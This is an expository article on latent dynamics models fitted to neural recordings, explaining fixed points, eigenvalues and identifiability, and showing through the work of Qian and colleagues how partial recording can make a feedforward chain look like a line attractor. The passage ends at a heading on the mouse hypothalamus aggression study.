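# Fitted latent dynamics models that reproduce neural activity but misdescribe its mechanism

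## What a fitted latent dynamics model is and what it is taken to show

A latent dynamics model describes mathematically how the activity of a population of neurons changes over time. Electrodes and microscopes can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, and their activity tends to rise and fall together in a small number of shared patterns, as Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) explain in *The geometry of cognition*. The model therefore summarizes the population's activity with a few unobserved numbers, called the latent state, and includes a rule for how those numbers change from one moment to the next. Researchers fit the rule by adjusting its parameters until the model reproduces the recorded activity.

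Many researchers then study the fitted rule as if it were the circuit's mechanism. For example, they look for states in which it can hold a memory, or work out how fast the memory fades. This step is riskier than fitting the model, because a model can reproduce activity very well and still contain the wrong rule.

### The common form

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), whose *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* supplies simulated datasets and measures for testing such models, write the general form in three lines:

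```
dz/dt = f(z, u)        latent dynamics
n     = g(z)           observation model
y     ~ Poisson(n)     recorded spikes
```

Here z is the latent state, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of neurons, and u is any input from outside the circuit. The function f gives the direction and speed of the state's movement, and drawing these as an arrow at every z gives the flow field. The observation model g turns the latent state into a firing rate for each neuron, and the spike counts y vary randomly around those rates. The experimenter measures y and has to infer z, f and g, and usually u as well.

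A one-bit memory makes this concrete. The task is to report the sign of the most recent input pulse: +1 after a positive pulse, −1 after a negative one, and no change in between. One rule that does the job needs a single latent variable:

```
dz/dt = (z − z³ + u) / τ,   with τ = 100 ms
```

Without input, the state does not change where z − z³ = 0, which gives fixed points at −1, 0 and +1. The state rises to +1 from z = 0.1 and falls to +1 from z = 1.2, so +1 is stable, and by symmetry so is −1. The point at 0 is unstable because even a tiny push sends the state toward −1 or +1. Stable fixed points are the simplest kind of attractor, a state or set of states that nearby activity moves toward and then stays in.

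To flip the memory from −1 to +1, a pulse must be stronger than about 0.385, the value at which the resting state near −1 vanishes, and must last until z has passed 0. After a weaker pulse, the state returns to −1. Two neurons could encode the memory by firing at rates of 10·exp(z) and 10·exp(−z) spikes per second. At z = +1, the first fires about 27 times a second and the second about 4 times. At z = −1, these rates are reversed.

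### Eigenvalues and time constants

Near a fixed point, even a curved flow field is nearly linear. A small displacement δ from the fixed point obeys dδ/dt ≈ Jδ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the slopes of f at that point. The eigenvalues of J are the growth rates of δ along particular directions. If an eigenvalue λ is real and negative, the displacement shrinks as exp(λt), with a time constant of −1/λ, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its initial size. If λ is positive, the displacement grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and indicate rotation, with the real part setting the decay and the imaginary part setting the frequency. A fixed point is a saddle if displacements shrink along some directions and grow along others, and saddles often lie on the boundary between two attractors.

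In the one-bit memory, the slope of f is (1 − 3z²)/τ. At z = ±1 the slope is −20 per second, so a disturbed memory recovers with a time constant of 50 ms. At z = 0 it is +10 per second, so a small deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 ms.

Many fitted models run in time steps instead, with z(t+1) = A z(t). An eigenvalue λ of A between 0 and 1 is the fraction of a displacement that remains after each step, and the time constant is −Δt/ln λ. With steps of 10 ms, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 95 ms, 0.99 gives about one second, and 0.999 gives about ten. If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the displacement never decays. A linear model then has a line attractor, a continuous line of stable states that can store a graded quantity, provided displacements in other directions decay and no constant push drives the state along the line. The time constant is very sensitive to eigenvalues near 1,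 the range that memory models use, so an error of less than one percent in an eigenvalue can turn a memory of one second into a memory of ten.

If the linear rule has a constant term b, its fixed point is (I − A)⁻¹b. *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* applies this formula to each regime of a model fitted to human brain recordings and treats the result as that regime's attractor.

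### From trained networks to recordings

No such formula exists for large nonlinear networks, so their fixed points have to be found by searching. The usual method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), who studied how trained artificial recurrent neural networks, which have feedback connections, solve tasks in *Opening the Black Box*. They defined q(x) = ½|F(x)|², half the squared speed of the network at state x. This quantity is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, so they minimized it from many starting states taken from the network's own activity. Minimizing q finds attractors, saddles and points that repel in every direction, whereas running the network forward finds only the attractors and running it backward finds only the points that repel in every direction.

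Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to hold three bits at once. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test what the saddles do, they raised the strength of an input pulse in small increments. With each increase the activity passed closer to a saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move it to the new memory. They could run this test because they had full control of the network's state and inputs.

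Neuroscientists later applied the same search to models fitted to recordings, where they have much less control. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* reports a search for fixed points in a recurrent network fitted to calcium signals from mice. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) stated their interpretation of a fitted model in their paper's title, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. Fixed points found this way are properties of the fitted model, and attributing them to the brain requires a further argument.

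Interpreting a fitted model also takes judgment, even when its equations are known. A numerical search for fixed points rarely reaches a speed of exactly zero, so the analyst sets a tolerance and accepts "slow points" below it. In *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for fitting neural dynamics, the tolerance is 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory network and 10⁻⁹ for motor cortex recordings. In *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026) object that such thresholds are subjective and that the linear approximation fails away from true fixed points.

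Their main example is a well-known network of 100 units that weighs one of two sensory signals depending on context. Its designers, who could inspect every weight, had explained it by a line attractor made of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues found instead that with the sensory input off, the activity moves slowly along a curve toward one stable fixed point. With the input on, an unstable fixed point separates two stable ones, one for each choice. The "line attractor" was therefore a useful shorthand for slow movement.

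### The main families of models

Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*. The five families of models that matter most here differ mainly in the form f can take.

- A linear dynamical system multiplies the state by a fixed matrix at each step and adds the input: z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t). Its eigenvalues describe its behavior completely.
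- A switching linear system has several such matrices and jumps between them. In the recurrent version the jump depends on where the latent state is, so that a patchwork of linear pieces can approximate a curved flow field.
- Sequential autoencoders use two networks. In LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), the best-known example, an encoder takes in the spikes of a whole trial and infers a starting state and, optionally, inputs. A recurrent network called the generator runs forward from there to produce the firing rates.
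- A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) uses a neural network for f itself, so that the network's output is the rate of change of the latent state.
- A low-rank recurrent network can have one unit per neuron, but its weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, J = MNᵀ, which confines the activity to a few dimensions.

Low-rank networks are unusually easy to analyze. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) show that if the units have piecewise-linear responses, one can find every fixed point of a network with N units and rank R by solving on the order of Nᴿ small linear systems. For an unrestricted network, the number of systems grows exponentially with N.

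Flexible model families usually fit better but are harder to interpret. Rigid families limit what a researcher can find. A linear system, for example, cannot have two separate stable points with an unstable one between them, so no setting of its parameters reproduces the flow field of the one-bit memory. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to a simulated system with two stable states, and the model merged both into a single fixed point.

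### Four claims that a good fit may seem to support

Suppose a model with two stable states and an unstable one between them fits recordings from some brain area very well. A researcher might draw any of four conclusions.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts activity. The usual evidence is reconstruction, or how well the model reproduces activity on trials or neurons held out from fitting. Prediction is useful in itself, for instance in a brain-computer interface, though philosophers disagree about whether prediction alone explains anything.

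Reconstructing the activity does not establish the bolder conclusion that the flow field is right and the circuit really has these two stable states. If trials last one second, a memory that decays with a time constant of ten seconds still keeps 90% of its value at the end, and in noisy data it looks much like a memory that never decays.

In *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias*, Shah, Krasa and colleagues (2025) fitted two versions of LFADS to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey making 107 kinds of reach. One was the standard version, and the other also received a constant input inferred separately for each trial. The two versions reconstructed the arm's movement about equally well, with scores of 0.842 and 0.844. But in the standard version all reaches shared a cluster of fixed points, while in the modified version each kind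 of reach had its own fixed point, which moved as the reach direction changed.

Which version is correct may depend on what counts as part of the system. Shah and colleagues saw the same split with simulated pendulums swinging under eight strengths of gravity. If gravity is an input, each pendulum has a single fixed point. If gravity is a state variable that never changes, the same physics has a row of fixed points, one for each strength. The recordings do not determine which description to use, and readers would get quite different pictures of motor cortex from a paper that reported only "many fixed points" and one that reported only "one fixed point".

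A fitted model is also taken to show that the dynamics arise in the recorded circuit, but they may depend on input from elsewhere. The one-bit memory could sit in another brain area that sends a steady signal u of +1 or −1, which the recorded area follows: dz/dt = (−z + u)/τ. The latent state of the recorded area would still settle at +1 or −1 and stay there. Yet this area has only one fixed point for any given input and would lose the bit at once if the signal stopped. When u is not recorded, a model can fit the same activity with different combinations of input and internal dynamics, so a good fit does not show where the memory is.

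The strongest claim is that the weights between the model's units match the synapses between neurons. Low-rank networks are easily read this way because each unit can stand for one recorded neuron. But a weight matrix acts only on the activity patterns that occur, so changing the weights in ways that affect only other patterns leaves the model's fit to the recording unchanged. When activity stays within a few dimensions, many such changes are possible.

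### Identifiability, and an ambiguity that does no harm

A model is identifiable if the available kind of data, in unlimited amount, would single it out, up to a stated class of equivalent descriptions. The qualification is necessary because a latent state has no natural axes. Take a linear model with matrix A and describe the same states in new coordinates, z′ = Pz. The matrix becomes PAP⁻¹:

```
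A = | 0.9   0   |    P = | 1  1 |    P A P⁻¹ = | 1.3  −0.4 |
    | 0     0.5 |        | 1  2 |              | 0.8   0.1 |
```

The two matrices look like different circuits. In A, the latent variables don't interact, and both decay. In PAP⁻¹, the first variable seems to amplify itself by 30% at every step while the second suppresses it. But both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, which with 10 ms steps correspond to time constants of 95 and 14 ms.

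The two matrices also give the same predictions. If a neuron's rate is the sum of the two original variables and the state starts at z = (1, 1), the rate goes 2, 1.4, 1.06. In the new coordinates, the state starts at (2, 3) and the rate is just the first variable, which also goes 2, 1.4, 1.06. No experiment on this neuron could favor one matrix over the other, and the choice doesn't matter as long as nobody reads the individual entries as excitation and inhibition. An ambiguity is harmful when two models predict the same recordings but have different fixed points or time constants, so that no change of coordinates turns one into the other.

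Under some conditions, only the harmless sort remains. Tolle and colleagues consider models in which the next latent state is a smooth function of the current one plus Gaussian noise of constant covariance. The observation model is also smooth and one-to-one, so different latent states always produce different firing rates. They prove, given one mild further condition on f, that any two such models with the same distribution of firing rates over time differ only by an affine map, z′ = Mz + c, which is the change of coordinates above plus a shift.

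How reassuring this is depends on the assumptions. If the electrodes record only some of the neurons involved, two different states of the circuit can produce the same recorded activity, so the observation model is no longer one-to-one. An unrecorded input breaks the assumption about the next state. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the distribution. Tolle and colleagues point out that, in practice, identification holds only for the states that the training trajectories visit. For example, a recording of the one-bit memory in which the bit never flips contains almost no information about the unstable point in the middle.

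### Testing a method where the answer is known

The true f of a brain area is unknown, so researchers test their methods on simulations. Versteeg and colleagues first train an artificial network, called the ground-truth network, on a task such as the three-bit memory. They can inspect this network's dynamics directly. They pick some of its units to serve as neurons, convert their activity into firing rates, and draw random spikes from those rates. They then train a second model to reproduce the spikes without access to the network. To compare the two, they line up the latent states with the best-fitting affine map, which removes harmless differences. For the three-bit memory, the fitted model should have stable fixed points at the corners of a cube and unstable ones along its edges.

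Some methods do this well. Pals and colleagues trained a low-rank network to remember an angle, which it did with an approximate ring attractor, a closed loop of nearly stable states. A second low-rank network, fitted to the activity of the first, recovered the ring. In another test, the fitted network recovered an oscillation and the right amount of noise. In *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems*, Rosinski, Feng and colleagues (2026) fitted a model whose parameters include the fixed points and their Jacobians. They tested it on a damped Duffing oscillator, which, like the one-bit memory, has stable points at ±1 and a saddle at 0. The model recovered all three points and their stability.

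These results are encouraging, but they were obtained under favorable conditions. Pals and colleagues fitted low-rank networks to a low-rank network, so the right answer was guaranteed to be in the model family. Versteeg and colleagues warn that choices made in simulating a dataset can dramatically change which models do best on it. A success therefore supports using the method on recordings that resemble the simulation, and how closely a real brain area resembles it is usually a matter of opinion. A failure supports a more general conclusion, because one clear counterexample refutes the idea that good reconstruction guarantees the right dynamics.

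Tolle and colleagues fitted a nonlinear model to a simulated system with two stable states, and varied the number of stimulation pulses in the training data from none to about 600. The model's predictions of the latent state were close to chance with no pulses and nearly perfect with the most. Yet its reconstruction performance stayed near its ceiling even when it failed to recover the latent state.

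The reason is that, during reconstruction, the model's encoder received the whole recorded sequence, so it could put the latent state in the right place at every moment, whether or not f would have taken it there. When Tolle and colleagues gave the model only a starting state and used f to compute the later states, its accuracy in predicting the recordings closely followed its accuracy on the latent state.

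## Two integrator circuits that a fitted model cannot tell apart

Electrodes usually reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects fitted models. They simulated circuits and hid most of the neurons, but otherwise made the fitting easy. They either gave the fitting procedure the input or used pure noise as input, and in most tests the fitted units obeyed the same equation as the simulated ones. Even so, the model fitted to one kind of memory circuit had the mechanism of another.

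### Two ways to add up an input

Both circuits are integrators, which means that they keep a running total of their input. The usual biological example is the circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. It has to turn brief movement commands into a steady position signal. Both circuits follow the same equation:

```
τ dz/dt = −z + J z + b u
```

Here z is the activity of D neurons, J is the matrix of connection weights between them, b sets how strongly the input u drives each neuron, and τ is the time constant of a single unconnected neuron. Without connections, activity would decay with time constant τ, so any longer memory has to come from J. If J has a real eigenvalue λ below 1, the corresponding pattern of activity decays with time constant τ/(1 − λ). This time constant is τ when λ is 0, 10τ when λ is 0.9 and 1,000τ when λ is 0.999.

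A line attractor circuit has one eigenvalue at or near 1 and the others well below 1. In the classic design, every neuron excites every other neuron with the same weight, 1/(D − 1). When all the neurons are equally active, each receives exactly enough excitation to replace what it loses, so activity stays at the level the input set. Differences in activity between neurons decay quickly. The weights are symmetric, meaning that neuron i affects neuron j as strongly as j affects i. The drawback is that the weights must be precise. If they are 1% too weak, a memory that should last forever decays with a time constant of 100τ.

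In a feedforward chain, no pattern of activity sustains itself. Each stage passes its activity to the next stage and then fades. If every stage also receives the input, the equations are

```
τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + u
τ dzⱼ/dt = −zⱼ + zⱼ₋₁ + u     for j = 2, …, D
```

All the eigenvalues are 0 and all the time constants equal τ. The chain can remember for much longer than τ because the stages do it together. If we add up the D equations, nearly everything cancels, since each stage receives what the previous one loses:

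```
τ d(z₁ + … + z_D)/dt = D·u − z_D
```

The total therefore integrates the input and loses only what leaves the last stage. Activity moves roughly one stage per τ, so an input stays in the total for about Dτ. Small errors in the weights degrade the integration much less than in a line attractor.

The chain is a non-normal network. A network is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ, which is true of every symmetric J. The activity patterns of a normal network are at right angles to one another and evolve separately, so the eigenvalues describe how long activity in each pattern lasts. In a non-normal network, patterns feed into other patterns, so activity can grow or travel for a long time even when every eigenvalue implies rapid decay.

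Qian and colleagues made each stage of the chain a pattern spread across all 500 neurons of their network, rather than a single neuron, so the sequence wasn't obvious in the recordings. They also added shortcuts from every stage to the last one, each adding half the weight of an ordinary link. The shortcuts leave all the eigenvalues at 0 but concentrate the activity in a few dimensions, as in a line attractor circuit.

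### The same high score for both circuits

In the first experiment, both networks had 500 neurons and received an input signal to integrate. The line attractor network had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 of 0.2. Qian and colleagues dropped the exact symmetry of the classic design for realism. They recorded 25 neurons (5%) from each network for 50τ and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent variables to each recording. The fitting procedure also received the input signal. Both fits were excellent.

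To classify the fitted dynamics they used a measure that Nair and colleagues had introduced in their study of aggression in mice. The line attractor score is

```
score = log₂(t₁ / t₂)
```

where t₁ and t₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants of the fitted model. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next one, and Nair and colleagues took scores above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. The reasoning is common in the field. A review, *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (2024), likewise treats one slow direction among many fast ones as indicating a line attractor.

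Both fitted models scored above 6, which means that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The true scores follow from the eigenvalues:

| | Line attractor network | Feedforward chain |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the weights | one 0.999, the rest 0.2 | all 0 |
| Longest time constant | 1,000τ | τ |
| Second-longest | 1.25τ | τ |
| True score | 9.6 | 0 |
| Score of the fitted model | above 6 | above 6 |

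For the line attractor network, the fitted model underestimated the longest time constant but had the right kind of flow field. For the chain, the slow direction was an artifact of the fit. The recorded activity lay on a slow line in the fitted flow field but away from the slow line in the true one.

Another, simpler weakness is that the score is a ratio, so it does not measure how long anything lasts. A model with time constants of 40 and 10 ms has a score of 2 but almost no memory.

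### How missing neurons change the fitted weights

To find out where the false slow mode comes from, Qian and colleagues turned to a case they could solve exactly. They drove every neuron of a linear network with independent white noise, which over a long recording pushes the activity in all directions evenly. The fitted model had one unit per recorded neuron. They chose its weights by maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which finds the most probable weights given the recording and a prior preference for small ones. For an endlessly long recording, the fitted weight matrix is

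```
A = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρ I)⁻¹
```

- B is the true weight matrix of all D neurons.
- S is the covariance matrix of their activity, which records how strongly each neuron varies and how closely each pair varies together.
- P selects the d recorded neurons from the D in the circuit, and Pᵀ is its transpose.
- ρ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights toward zero, and I is the d × d identity matrix.

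This is a linear regression. The term P S Pᵀ is the covariance among the recorded neurons, and P B S Pᵀ is the covariance between the recorded neurons and the total input each one receives from the circuit. If the experimenter records every neuron and ρ goes to 0, the formula reduces to B S S⁻¹ = B, so the fit is exactly right.

If some neurons are hidden, it helps to split the matrices into recorded (r) and hidden (h) parts. With ρ going to 0, the formula becomes

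```
A = B_rr + B_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹
```

The first term holds the true weights among the recorded neurons. The second is the error, which arises because the regression attributes input from hidden neurons to whichever recorded neurons vary with it. Any regression that leaves out a relevant variable has the same problem. Recording for longer doesn't remove the error, because the formula already assumes unlimited recording time.

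*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a different problem. Its analysis assumes that the experimenter knows the true weights of each recorded neuron, which no real experiment provides. Even then, the reconstructed latent dynamics can vary widely between very sparse samples of neurons. That error is random, whereas the error in the formula above has a consistent direction for a given circuit and choice of neurons.

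### The smallest chain

Two neurons are enough to see the bias. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with weight 1, both receive independent noise, and the experimenter records only neuron 2:

```
τ dz₁/dt = −z₁ + noise
τ dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁ + noise
```

Scale the noise so that an isolated neuron has a variance of 1, and write s₁₂ for the covariance of neurons 1 and 2, s₂₂ for the variance of neuron 2, and so on. Once the activity has settled into its long-run statistics, the covariances stop changing, so gains and losses must balance:

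```
2 s₁₁ = 2              →  s₁₁ = 1
2 s₁₂ = s₁₁            →  s₁₂ = 1/2
2 s₂₂ = 2 + 2 s₁₂      →  s₂₂ = 3/2
```

The left side of each line is the loss, with a factor of 2 because both members of the pair decay. The right side is the gain from noise and from the connection. Neuron 2's only input from the circuit is z₁, so its fitted weight onto itself is s₁₂/s₂₂ = 1/3, while the true weight is 0. The fitted time constant is therefore τ/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5τ instead of τ. In the slides for their talk, Qian and colleagues call this false connection a "spurious autapse". An autapse is a synapse that a neuron makes onto itself.

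Now add a third neuron to the end of the chain and record only that one. The covariances of the first two stay the same, and three more equations follow:

```
2 s₁₃ = s₁₂            →  s₁₃ = 1/4
2 s₂₃ = s₁₃ + s₂₂      →  s₂₃ = 7/8
2 s₃₃ = 2 + 2 s₂₃      →  s₃₃ = 15/8
```

The fitted weight is s₂₃/s₃₃ = 7/15, which gives a time constant of 1.875τ.

The last line of each set implies that the fitted time constant, in units of τ, equals the variance of the last neuron. This variance grows with every added stage because noise accumulates along the chain. The fitted time constant is about 3.5τ with 10 neurons and about 11τ with 100, where the corresponding eigenvalue is 0.91. For a long chain of D neurons, it is roughly 2τ√(D/π).

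The last neuron in a long chain changes slowly because all the earlier stages smooth its input. But a model with a single unit can produce slow changes only if that unit excites itself.

The false model fits closely but not exactly. In the two-neuron chain, the correlation between neuron 2's activity now and its activity a time t later is exp(−t/τ)·(1 + t/3τ), while the fitted model gives exp(−2t/3τ). These are 0.49 and 0.51 after a delay of τ, and 0.10 and 0.14 after 3τ. The difference would be easy to miss in a short, noisy recording, but an unlimited recording would reveal it.

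So in this small case the data do contain evidence against the fitted model, but no one-unit model is right. Tolle and colleagues distinguish this error, which calls for a richer family of models, from the error that remains when the right model is in the family but the data can't single it out. The second error calls for more informative data, such as recordings made during stimulation.

### Recording more of the chain

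Suppose the experimenter records only the last d neurons of a chain in which each stage is a single neuron. Qian and colleagues show that the fitted weights are then exactly right for every recorded neuron except the first, whose input comes from a hidden neuron. As the hidden part of the chain gets longer, the first recorded neuron's fitted weight onto itself approaches 1. The fitted model becomes a short chain whose first stage never decays. One of its eigenvalues is 1 and the others are 0, so it is a perfect line attractor by the usual criterion.

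In simulations with 25 neurons recorded from chains of up to 1,000, the two longest fitted time constants separated rapidly once the chain exceeded a certain length. The separation depends on the fraction of the circuit that the electrodes reach, which an experimenter rarely knows for a real brain area.

Small changes in a chain's weights can also change its eigenvalues greatly. In a chain of 25 neurons with weights of 1, every eigenvalue is 0. Adding a connection from the last neuron back to the first with a weight of one millionth gives eigenvalues that satisfy λ²⁵ = 10⁻⁶, so their size rises to 0.58. Even a nearly perfect estimate of the weights can therefore give poor eigenvalues. Qian and colleagues note that, for this reason, fitted chains in practice have several eigenvalues well above 0 instead of just one.

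### Circuits that partial recording does not distort in this way

Symmetric circuits don't acquire false slow modes. If two neurons excite each other with weight 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, so the true time constants are 2τ and 0.67τ. If the experimenter records only one neuron, the formula gives a weight of 0.25 and a time constant of 1.33τ, which lies between the true ones.

This holds in general. For one neuron recorded from a symmetric circuit, the fitted weight is an average of the true eigenvalues in which slow patterns count for more, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Qian and colleagues prove a version for any number of recorded neurons. If the fitted and true eigenvalues are each ranked from largest to smallest, then as ρ goes to 0, each fitted eigenvalue is no larger than the true one of the same rank. For normal circuits that aren't symmetric, they prove the weaker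 result that the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones. This still allows a gap between the top two fitted eigenvalues when the circuit has no such gap.

A true line attractor also still appears in the fitted model. If the top eigenvalue of a symmetric circuit is 1 − ε and its pattern is spread across the neurons at random, fitting lowers that eigenvalue by at most an amount proportional to εD/d. With the eigenvalues of the first experiment and 5% of the neurons recorded, the fitted top eigenvalue would be at least about 0.969. The fitted memory would therefore last at least 32τ, compared with a true 1,000τ, and the second time constant would be at most 1.25τ. The score would still be above 4.6. A researcher would correctly report a line attractor but might underestimate its memory by a factor of up to 30.

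### Low-rank circuits and false rhythms

Fitted models can also misdescribe low-rank networks, which Qian and colleagues studied as well. These networks have weights B = MNᵀ, where M and N each have r columns. The columns of N determine which patterns of activity the network responds to, and the columns of M determine the patterns it produces in response. If the two sets of patterns are at right angles, the network's responses don't feed back to drive further responses. All its eigenvalues are then 0, and it works like a two-stage chain with a strong link between the stages.

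A strong link makes the bias much worse. If the weight in the two-neuron chain is k instead of 1, the same equations give a fitted time constant of (1 + k²/2)τ. For k = 10 this is 51τ, although the circuit retains almost nothing of its earlier activity after a few τ. The downstream neuron is mostly a smoothed copy of the upstream one, so it barely changes from one instant to the next, and the regression fits this smoothness as slow decay. In this case, a check at longer delays would reveal the error. After 5τ the neuron's true correlation with its earlier activity is about 0.04, while the fitted model gives 0.91.

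In the full low-rank network of rank r, r fitted eigenvalues approach 1 as the weights get stronger. With a finite recording and little noise, only r − 1 of them do. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in a rank-2 network, and the model they fitted had a false line attractor. A model fitted to a rank-3 network had a false plane of nearly stable states. The fitted models' traces almost perfectly matched the recorded activity. A latent linear model fitted to the same networks by a more sophisticated method also had a few greatly inflated time constants.

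Real neurons have limited firing rates, so Qian and colleagues also tried networks in which the activity passes through a saturating function (tanh). In a linear network an eigenvalue above 1 would make the activity grow without limit, and the fit would be visibly wrong. Saturation stops the growth, so larger errors can go unnoticed. One simulated network had low-rank, non-normal weights with eigenvalues of 0.5 ± 0.5i, which means that small disturbances spiral into a single stable fixed point and die out. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% or 10% of its neurons and fitted models by four methods:

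- MAP estimation, as above.
- CORNN, a fast method that treats the fitting as a convex optimization problem, which has no misleading local optima. It assumes slightly different single-unit dynamics, so they changed the simulated network to match.
- Backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks, which traces errors backward through the sequence of time steps.
- FORCE, which adjusts the weights continually while the network runs, to keep its output close to the target.

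All four methods gave the wrong attractors. Many fits overestimated the eigenvalues and contained a limit cycle, a self-sustaining rhythm that the simulated network could not produce. Models fitted to other low-rank networks had false stable fixed points or lacked real ones.

Giving the model extra units to stand in for the hidden neurons may not fix this. Qian and colleagues added 200 of them in one test with backpropagation, and the eigenvalues were still wrong. Extra units let the model represent the correct solution, but the fitting procedure still has to find it, and it may fit the recording little better than a wrong one.

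### Why a small latent space favors attractors

The bias comes partly from missing electrodes and partly from how researchers choose the number of latent variables. They commonly take the smallest number that explains a set share of the variance in the recording. For the two integrators of the first experiment, this rule would select at most two latent variables.

With two latent variables, a chain can have only two stages. If each stage has the time constant τ of a single neuron, the chain's memory lasts about 2τ, far less than the recorded activity lasts. The model can then produce such a long memory only with an eigenvalue close to 1, which makes it an approximate attractor. Choosing two dimensions therefore rules out the chain before the fitting begins, even if the experimenter recorded every neuron.

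Preferring models with few variables is normally good scientific practice, but it can mislead here. The smallest model that captures the variance is the simplest description of the *activity*, but the circuit may have produced that activity in a complicated way.

A related problem arises in models of a single neuron. In the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the nerve impulse, the current through the membrane depends on the voltage and on three hidden variables that govern the ion channels. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated these equations and trained models on current and voltage alone. The prediction error dropped sharply up to three latent variables and only gradually after that, so three would be a natural choice. But when they decoded the hidden variables under new patterns of stimulation, three latent variables explained only 38% of the variance,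 compared with 81% for five and 84% for six.

With the voltage under experimental control, Zang and colleagues could decode the fastest hidden variable well enough to explain more than 99% of its variance, but the model's implied rate of change for this variable did not match the true equation. This is partly because a small error in a variable's state produces a large error in its rate of change when the time constant is short.

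### Whether real circuits resemble chains

The counterexample matters more if memory circuits are likely to use chains. Two of the same researchers have since examined when to expect this. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) gave linear networks the task of reproducing a number after a delay, and varied the penalty on strong connections relative to the penalty on high activity.

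When strong connections were penalized, the best solution was a single self-sustaining pattern, as in a line attractor. When activity was penalized, the best networks resembled chains with some feedback, which kept the memory signal small during the delay and amplified it just in time for the answer. In nonlinear networks, too, solutions that stored the memory in stable fixed points disappeared once the penalty on activity was large enough.

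As the penalty on activity increased, the weights of the linear networks involved more and more patterns, but the activity stayed in a few dimensions. A model fitted to a partial recording would therefore miss most of the mechanism if its latent dimension were chosen by explained variance. Ordinary training also favors small weights, so artificial networks trained on memory tasks tend toward line attractors for reasons that may not apply to brains. A line attractor in such a network is therefore weak support for one found in a fitted model of a brain area.

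Chains can be sensitive to noise, however. Qian and Pehlevan prove that, in the linear networks, total activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise can't fall below the square of the delay, so the networks with the least activity were the most sensitive. When the researchers also penalized sensitivity to noise, the dimension of the activity grew along with the number of patterns in the weights. A chain-like circuit that has to withstand noise should therefore be easier to recognize than one that doesn't.

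Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce one summary signal from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area that helps hold a planned movement in memory. Networks with an intermediate penalty on activity best predicted a later part of the signal that they hadn't been trained on. In these networks, pushing activity along directions that explained little of the variance could flip the remembered choice, as other researchers had found in the mouse data. These results make chain-like dynamics a serious candidate in at least one brain area, but they don't establish how common such dynamics are.

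### What the simulations leave open

Qian and colleagues present their simulations as proofs of concept, not as estimates of how often fitted models go wrong in practice. The exact results apply to linear networks, and most of the nonlinear tests used low-rank networks. The input was always either known or white noise. They set aside unrecorded input from other brain areas, which is a separate source of error. They also considered recordings from a single trial, so their results don't rule out methods that use many repetitions of the same trial.

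A delay embedding describes a system's state by present and past measurements together, and under suitable conditions it can make up for unmeasured variables. Qian and colleagues tried it on their two integrators with up to 20 delays, covering about 4τ, but the results did not appear to separate the two circuits either.

They regard direct stimulation of the neurons as the obvious test, and a calculation for the single recorded neuron supports this. If the last neuron in a chain of 100 is stimulated, only 5% of the effect on that neuron remains after 3τ. The fitted model, with its time constant of about 11τ, predicts that 77% would remain.

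But a stimulus can distinguish the two circuits only if it is well targeted. If it raises all the stages of a chain by the same amount, each stage after the first receives from the one before it exactly what it loses. Activity then stays elevated until the chain empties from the front, and the last stage empties after about 100τ. Over any shorter period, the response would look like that of a line attractor. When each stage is a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, stimulating a broad group of cells can easily raise many stages at once. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely the stimulus must be targeted.

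The guarantees that Tolle and colleagues offer for stimulation data don't cover this case. Their method correctly recovered a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable states from such data, but each of these systems had only two latent variables, and the fitted model also had two. A chain of 500 stages observed through 25 neurons also violates their theorem's condition that the observation model be one-to-one.

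## The line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus and its test by stimulation

Nair and colleagues introduced the line attractor score in a study of aggression in male mice. They examined neurons that carry an estrogen receptor in the VMHvl, a small region of the hypothalamus. Stimulating these neurons with light makes a mouse attack, and silencing them blocks natural attacks, but very few of them are active specifically during an attack. The researchers therefore looked for an aggression signal in the population as a whole, and the model they fitted contained an approximate line attractor. A later experiment tested this model by stimulating neurons identified from it.

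### A slow dimension that follows aggression

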